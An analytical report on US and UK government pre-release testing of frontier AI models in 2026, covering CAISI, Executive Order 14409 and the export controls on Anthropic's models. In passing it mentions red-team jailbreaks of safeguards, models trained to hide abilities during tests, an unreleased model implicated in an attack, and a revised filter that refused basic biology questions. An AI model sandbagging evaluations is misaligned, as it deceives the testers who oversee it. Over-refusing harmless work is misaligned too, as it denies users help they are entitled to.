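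On 5 May 2026 the US centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan. The full texts are not public. In its 2024 announcement, NIST wrote mostly about safety risks and ways to reduce them, whereas in 2026 it stressed national security and the state of international competition in AI, and did not mention Britain. The new agreements support testing in classified settings. Staff from across the government may take part, and they also give the centre their views through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from several agencies.

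CAISI said in the same announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover tests after release, and one model may undergo several evaluations, so the centre could have seen far fewer than 40 models before release. Still, the total shows that it was doing a lot of work for its size.

Nine days after the announcement, a letter to the administration, published as Punchbowl News' *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026), asked which policies would close the gap left if a company withheld a model or security information "for financial or political reasons." Voluntary agreements cannot close that gap on their own, because the companies most likely to refuse are also free not to sign.

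### What developers changed after a test

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two government centres in autumn 2025. According to the AI Security Institute, these accounts describe how testers and companies found weaknesses together and repaired them. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, adds that the developers had given testers deep access to their systems. The testers and the companies vouch for the same repairs, which is better than one side's word alone. But both wanted the partnership to continue, and neither had much reason to describe a failed repair.

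The six-hour attack on OpenAI's chatbot is a more specific case. Xander Davies, the head of the British team, described his work to the New York Times, and his team shares the problems it finds with the companies. His account is good evidence that the safeguards had a weakness, but weaker evidence that they improved before release, because any fix to OpenAI's "newest" chatbot may have come after customers started using it.

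The minister who spoke about Mythos and Fable in June 2026 said only that early access had helped to identify risks in advance, which does not show that Anthropic altered either model. Early warning can be valuable even if the developer changes nothing, because banks and hospitals can start patching their own software.

NIST likewise says that its agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of dozens of vulnerabilities comes from the annual report of the British department responsible for the institute. Together, these sources are strong evidence that government testers find flaws the developers missed. They give much less information about how many flaws a company fixed before launch and how many it chose not to fix. A government could publish those two numbers, along with the time each repair took, without revealing how the attacks worked.

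### Money, staff and a direct line to the White House

Expert help attracts developers to government testing, and Britain spends far more on that help than the United States does. UK AISI has about £66 million a year, and the government set aside £240 million for it in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. The institute has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. CAISI has $10 million a year, or at most an average of $2 million for each of the five developers with agreements.

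Frequent changes of director at the American centre make matters worse, because much of a voluntary arrangement depends on personal trust, which a developer has to rebuild with each new director. Collin Burns, who was director for four days in April, had worked for Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some officials thought the White House removed him because of its feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, also left within months, and by November the head of the centre's parent institute was running it as well.

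In June 2026, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements until the order was complete. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

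OpenAI was among the companies that defended CAISI in talks with the administration. It wanted a tester that the public would believe, and it probably also feared that national-security officials would do the testing instead. Analysts told the Journal that developers might have to change their release plans if those officials could judge a model risky and delay it. CAISI had no such power, and it had known the leading companies since the Biden administration. Companies may give a more honest account of what went wrong to a tester that cannot punish them.

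That advantage is at risk if the testers work for the people who can apply the pressure. By November, officials had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could weaken or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks that treating model safety as a national-security matter also sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think the arrangement raises the status of a neglected centre and could perhaps bring it more money.

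In October, however, the White House cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for its plan to move three of the centre's officials, according to CNA. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. White House influence therefore came before the informal reporting that alarmed the critics.

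The evidence so far favours the critics on openness, because the centre stopped publishing while Cairncross was helping to manage it. Their more serious concern, that officials might change the findings, remains speculative. There is little evidence yet for the hopeful reading, although a better budget would take time to arrive.

The centre's purpose has also become less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the use of independent evaluators, some of them embedded in the companies, and Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. A company can limit or end the access of a government centre that depends on voluntary agreements, just as it can with a private evaluator, and the private firm may have more staff.

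UK AISI is not independent of ministers either, since it is part of a government department. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left a parliamentary committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The date it finally offered fell when members were away. Even so, the institute was still publishing findings about named models in December, months after its American counterpart had stopped.

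### When Washington wants to go first

In September 2026 cooperation between the two governments nearly broke down. The US national cyber director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that Politico first reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before its partners saw the models, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

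The policy makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software will find them in American software too, and each extra organisation with a copy of the model or unguarded access to it is another possible source of leaks. But the British institute had tested such models for years, and its results had helped the companies. If the policy applied to every model, either American officials must also have cleared GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI gave it to the institute, or OpenAI must have ignored them. The policy may also have been newer than the official suggested.

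Anthropic seems to have complied with the request, though it did not comment on it. Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, citing Politico, reports that the company said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. This statement makes a purely commercial reason for the limited access unlikely, although Anthropic may have been following older restrictions as well as the new request.

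The US government had already blocked Anthropic from giving its latest models to foreign nationals, so the company knew what could happen if it displeased Washington. Britain, by contrast, could offer good testers and friendly relations. A developer that values both governments will still usually give priority to the one that can do it more harm.

The order of testing matters even if both governments get a turn. Suppose the Americans use all 30 days of their window and the British need two weeks. The developer waits 30 days if they test at the same time, but if the British have to start after the Americans finish, it either waits 44 days or launches without the British test. A company competing to release first would be tempted to launch, even if it had no objection to British testing.

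On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give models to UK AISI before release without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change.

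If that is right, Britain got its access back by bargaining with another government rather than with the companies. It may have to do so again, because the administration that dropped the request can revive it. The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI, at least, was still cooperating.

### What allies could get of Claude Mythos

Other governments had even less to bargain with. After UK AISI showed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised to publish model-testing advice in July. Britain could share its methods and some of its findings this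 way, but not Mythos itself, because Anthropic controlled who used it.

The US government also influenced who got access. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let another 70 organisations use the Mythos preview, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. It cited national security and a concern that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the US government. An ally that asked for access was therefore competing with US agencies for computing power. Anthropic did add 150 organisations in June, but it soon had less freedom to choose its partners.

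By August, the companies needed the administration's explicit approval for their lists of partners, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies took part voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate. The administration had earlier blocked two of Anthropic's models and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, so the company might treat an official's objection as a refusal even if it had no legal force. An allied government that wants early access to an American model therefore has to persuade the developer and make sure the administration does not object.

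A government that fails to get early access can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, but criminals can download that model on the same day. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For an ally worried about cyberattacks, early access to a closed model therefore gives roughly half a year's warning, and less if the gap keeps shrinking.

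## How did disagreement among developers shape the US testing framework of 2026?

The negotiation began with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own, and the company feared hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. It gave the model to about 50 organisations instead, so they could fix their own software first. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the members of this programme, Project Glasswing, as American technology companies and financial institutions whose software supports much of the internet.

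No rule obliged a rival with a similar model to show the same restraint. OpenAI soon had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI. OpenAI also limited its model to selected partners, though less tightly. The White House blocked Anthropic from adding more organisations to Glasswing but, as Kahn noted, did not scrutinise the growth of OpenAI's programme as closely. No published rule explained why the two companies were treated differently.

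Officials started working on a rule within weeks. At the end of April, the national cyber director's office met with technology and security companies, then with their trade groups, to discuss the risks of models like Mythos. The office was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). That week, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the options ranged from a formal government review to early government access with no power to block a release.

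### The May draft

The draft that leaked in May took the milder option. Developers could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, hand it over for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would run the secret tests that set the threshold. Officials would also help choose the "trusted partners" who got a model early so they could patch their systems. Most of the draft concerned the government's own computer security.

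According to Kahn, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the scheme. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, also reported that OpenAI supported it. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, citing reports in The Information and elsewhere, says companies still tried to shorten the 90-day wait to 14 days. It does not name the companies, so some may have supported the order and wanted only a shorter wait.

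A 90-day window would also have been hard for the testers. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If all six had qualified and each review had taken the full 90 days, officials would have had about six models under review at any time, compared with two if reviews had taken 30 days.

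David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March, was the most important opponent. He attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not try to stop it. He changed his position the night before the signing. According to Politico, as summarised by Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

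In the delay game, a developer that would otherwise wait alone gains most from a common rule. This fits Anthropic, which was already holding back Mythos, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, which had restricted GPT-5.5. Meta and xAI were not known to be holding back a comparable model, so a common window would have delayed them without replacing a wait they already had.

They did not necessarily oppose testing itself. Musk's company xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI two weeks earlier. The order was voluntary, so Anthropic could not have counted on it to make anyone else wait.

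The government was divided too. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other supporters of the president signed a letter asking him to require AI models to be tested and approved before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

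### Who stopped the signing?

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft only the day before. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way.

The public statements explain little about Trump's decision not to sign the order. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Musk wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Mark Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards.

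Everything else comes from unnamed sources. Several outlets reported that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg together changed the president's mind. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to Semafor, they succeeded because they could appeal to like-minded officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

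The evidence for Sacks's role is fairly strong, since several accounts agree on it and on his reasons. It is weaker for Musk and Zuckerberg, whose denials and the timing given by Axios could both be right if Trump had decided before he spoke to them on Thursday morning. One of Axios's sources mainly blamed the president himself, who "just hates regulation", but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump signed almost the same text 12 days later.

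Some companies had narrower worries about the draft. One industry source asked why the Treasury, which has little history in software security, would lead efforts to find and fix flaws. The source also wondered whether a company that had given the American government a model for 90 days could still share it with allies that wanted to run their own tests. This became a real dispute four months later, when Washington asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI.

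Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wrote between the cancellation and the signing, accepted that under the draft a company that took part would release its models later than one that stayed out, and that officials could favour some firms when choosing trusted partners. But they thought developers too would be worse off without the draft, because the government would still seek access to powerful models, privately and on terms that changed from case to case.

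### What Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the leaked draft and found two notable differences.

| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Longest government access before release | 90 days | 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Advice from the head of its standards institute | Advice from the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |
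| Threshold for a covered model | Secret tests under the NSA | Secret tests; the NSA's director decides |
| Trusted partners | Government helps to choose | Government and developer choose together |
| Compulsory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |

Companies that wanted less delay gained from the cut in the window from 90 days to 30, which was much closer to the 14 days they had reportedly sought. The opponents got very little else. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be the vice president's lawyer, thought Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war". Sacks called the shorter window a game changer because companies could now take part without holding up their releases.

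How long the public waits for a model depends on when the government's access period ends. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government gets a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". Many press reports describe the period as 30 days before public release, which would mean a shorter wait. If officials use all 30 days and the partners then need three weeks to patch their systems, the public gets the model after 51 days. The order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies or for agreeing on the partners, so a slow agency could add weeks before or after the 30 days.

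The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company training a new model may not know whether it will reach the secret threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency writes a standard. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate because their own governments may object if they hand a model to an American spy agency.

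The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

The clause against compulsory licensing gives developers limited protection. It restricts only what officials can do under the testing section, and another part of the order preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer whose model officials kept for 40 days could complain but could not sue under the order.

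### Two months of drafting

The order gave officials until 1 August to design a framework with the developers. In the meantime, they dealt with new models one at a time. In late June, they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Altman told his staff in a memo that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" and that he would work with officials and the rest of the industry on something more sustainable, according to Axios, which cited The Information's account of the memo. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, the day after news that the administration had approved the release.

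A written rule with a 30-day limit was probably better for a company in OpenAI's position than a request with no end date. Sacks wanted fewer restrictions altogether. He wrote publicly that month that the country would abandon the strategy of winning the race with China through innovation "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Officials were negotiating with companies over release standards by 2 July, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Four weeks later the text was nearly final, but outsiders still did not know how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it would really be voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

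On 3 August an official told CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House briefed companies at staff level the next day. Published accounts differ on who had seen what and who agreed to what.

- **Before the briefing:** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Semafor reported on the morning of the briefing, from unnamed people, that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the three had commented on an early version and had not seen the finished one.
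- **At the briefing:** Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a variety of smaller companies. She describes the text as a current draft, although the White House had called it complete. Two days later, a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room.
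- **Afterwards:** Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreements, as Campus Technology noted, so the companies may have accepted the text in general without promising to submit any model.

Even on the most generous account, three companies with the most advanced models could suggest changes, while others only heard the result. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. But a company that learns of the framework after officials have finished it can do little except decide whether to join.

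### What the framework reportedly contains

The White House did not publish the framework, so what is known about it comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a model qualifies for review if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses risks to national security. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves little time to fix any problems they find.

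During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would make the rule much stricter than an ordinary test before launch. A company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, and an unreleased OpenAI model was partly behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limiting staff access would reduce that risk during the review, but it would also keep the developer from using its best model for a month. The reported wording could also mean only the people who handle the government's copy.

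The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open-weight models once a developer has released them. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia's staff took part in the briefings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who supports open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. Nobody has shown that Huang asked for this exclusion or that the meetings led to it.

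Officials cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, which is a reason to test it beforehand, while the developer can still change or withhold it. The exclusion of open models probably has more to do with politics, or with the wish to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, than with any technical obstacle.

### Has anyone published, signed or used it?

The framework was unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). There is no public record of a company signing it. When officials met six developers on 3 December, they set dates for the separate September accord, and CNA's account of the meeting does not mention the framework.

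It is harder to tell whether officials have used the framework. In August companies were seeking the administration's approval for their lists of early users, much as the order envisages. In September officials wanted to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did. Both practices fit the framework, but officials had done similar things with Mythos and GPT-5.6 before it existed. Google had also said in July that it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell reviews under it from the informal arrangements it was meant to replace.

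The administration's own interest may also have shifted. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction" with the September accord, which relies on companies to police themselves. The accord did not cancel the June order, so the two approaches coexist.

### Should the rules be secret?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies know its contents. The secrecy also forces developers that officials did not brief to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Companies that know the terms can better judge whether their next model will qualify.

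The White House official answered that an unclassified document does not have to be broadcast to everyone. That is a weak justification, but there is a better one for keeping the tests secret, as the order requires. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to hide its abilities during the test, and criminals could learn which attacks officials fear most. This reason does not apply to the length of the review or the rules on who gets early access. The order does not classify those parts of the framework, and officials could publish them without revealing any test or the secret threshold.

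### Is it a licence in disguise?

Critics on both sides of American politics say the framework amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it, even though Congress has passed no law giving them this authority.

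The article's main evidence is the order of events in June. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI openly limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, but it had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models. Adam Conner, who wrote both this article and *The Many Open Questions*, also worries that officials could secretly approve one company's model while holding back a rival's. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

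Defenders can point to the clause against licensing and to the official position that companies take part voluntarily. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that a written process limits officials more than back-channel requests do. Later events support the critics' main point, at least for the leading developers, since a company that has watched the government take a rival's model off the market is unlikely to feel free to refuse. But the pressure came from export controls, which the government would have had without the framework. A published framework with firm deadlines might have protected companies from some of that pressure.

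Ropes & Gray describes how a voluntary scheme can gradually become compulsory, even if no official threatens anyone. Once most large developers take part, customers and courts may come to regard participation as normal care and a company that stays out as negligent. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, instead wants a law under which a civilian agency oversees frontier models and the public can see and question its decisions.

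### Does it favour the largest companies?

Smaller developers and those that publish open-weight models complained to Nolan that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private talks. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Their main fear was that if the government reviewed only closed models, customers might treat those as approved and avoid the rest. Banks and hospitals seem especially likely to do so because they worry about liability.

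The choice of trusted partners could widen the gap between large and small companies. A company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can fix its software and start building products sooner. The largest technology firms are natural candidates because so many others depend on their software, and several of them also develop AI. Smaller companies would have more reason to trust the selection if the government published its criteria and the partners' names.

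Exclusion also has advantages. A developer outside the framework does not wait 30 days, lose the use of its model or send it to the NSA, which may help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The complaints that review is a heavy burden and that exclusion from it is unfair are hard to reconcile unless the value of approval to customers outweighs the harm the delay does to the developer. So far that is doubtful, because the government does not publish a list of the models it has reviewed, and customers learn of a review only if the developer or the press reveals it.

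Chinese companies may benefit most from the exclusion, since they make many of the best open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exclusion could unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

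Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, answered that the framework was never suited to Chinese models, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate. Washington has other options for those models, such as restricting American companies that host them. His argument explains why the framework cannot cover Moonshot or Alibaba, but not why it leaves out American companies that publish their weights and might have agreed to a test.

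## What happens when a government puts pressure on a single developer?

In 2026 the US government pressured individual AI developers in three disputes. The Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The export controls had the most visible effect, because customers worldwide lost access to two of the most capable models within hours.

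### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

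Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

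The next morning officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. According to the company's side, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that the caller did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either of two top AI models. It threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

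The order covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Americans could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

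Officials apparently wanted the models to go offline. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that this would have to happen, and Lutnick answered that it was the goal.

### Did the law allow it?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier export control on a particular frontier model.

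The letter cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the power to control exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that there was some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

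It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A customer sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, while the trained parameters stay on those computers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, a step that would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

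In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nonetheless thought the order was legally plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyberweapons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the dispute. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably the only quick way to get its products back on the market. It was preparing to list its shares and could not easily leave its best products offline for months while judges considered the meaning of "export".

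### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw after a credible partner reported it, and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

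In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic argued that no developer could make such safeguards perfect, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop all new releases.

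It later reported that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

These tests are fairly good evidence that the flaw itself gave attackers little help, although Anthropic ran them and had an interest in the result. They are weaker evidence about the danger of leaving Fable online, because a wider hole in its safeguards could have exposed the hacking ability that Anthropic itself had thought too dangerous to sell. A less capable model would not pose that risk even without safeguards. An administration official made a similar distinction to Axios, saying that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. That explains why officials singled out Anthropic, but not why they needed the model offline within 90 minutes.

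Officials may have had a second reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that an organisation with links to China had got hold of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to the developer said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

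The jailbreak may have given some officials an opportunity to do something they already wanted to do. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic could have addressed either concern more easily if the letter had stated it.

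Officials could easily have defended a short pause while testers examined Amazon's report, but they have not published evidence strong enough to justify a worldwide shutdown.

### How Anthropic got its models back

By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. The talks stalled two days later, then resumed. Tom Brown, a co-founder with a technical background, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes.

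On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The list of approved organisations had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

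He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded three promises, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The company's own announcement went into more detail:

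- **Testing:** The government would get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Information:** Anthropic would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- **Research:** It would set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for official tests.
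- **Standards:** It would work with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it stopped more harmless requests too. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained after Fable's return that it handled fewer coding tasks and refused basic biology questions.

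Much of the list was not new. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI and said the list included existing work. The main additions seem to be more computing power, more staff and earlier reporting.

The threat of a penalty may matter more than the promises themselves. Lutnick's letter lets Commerce bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, whereas the group pledges of 2023 and 2026 had no penalty. But Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the specific terms are undisclosed and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls. The letter also gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments, and the company cannot be sure what would count as a breach.

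The accounts of the safeguards also remain hard to reconcile. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have believed this and still wanted stronger safeguards for a model this capable. But if its researchers rated the original safeguards that highly, the case for an emergency shutdown is weaker.

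### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it had shown GPT-5.6 to the government. At the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company described this as a "short-term step" towards a wider release. Altman wrote publicly that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

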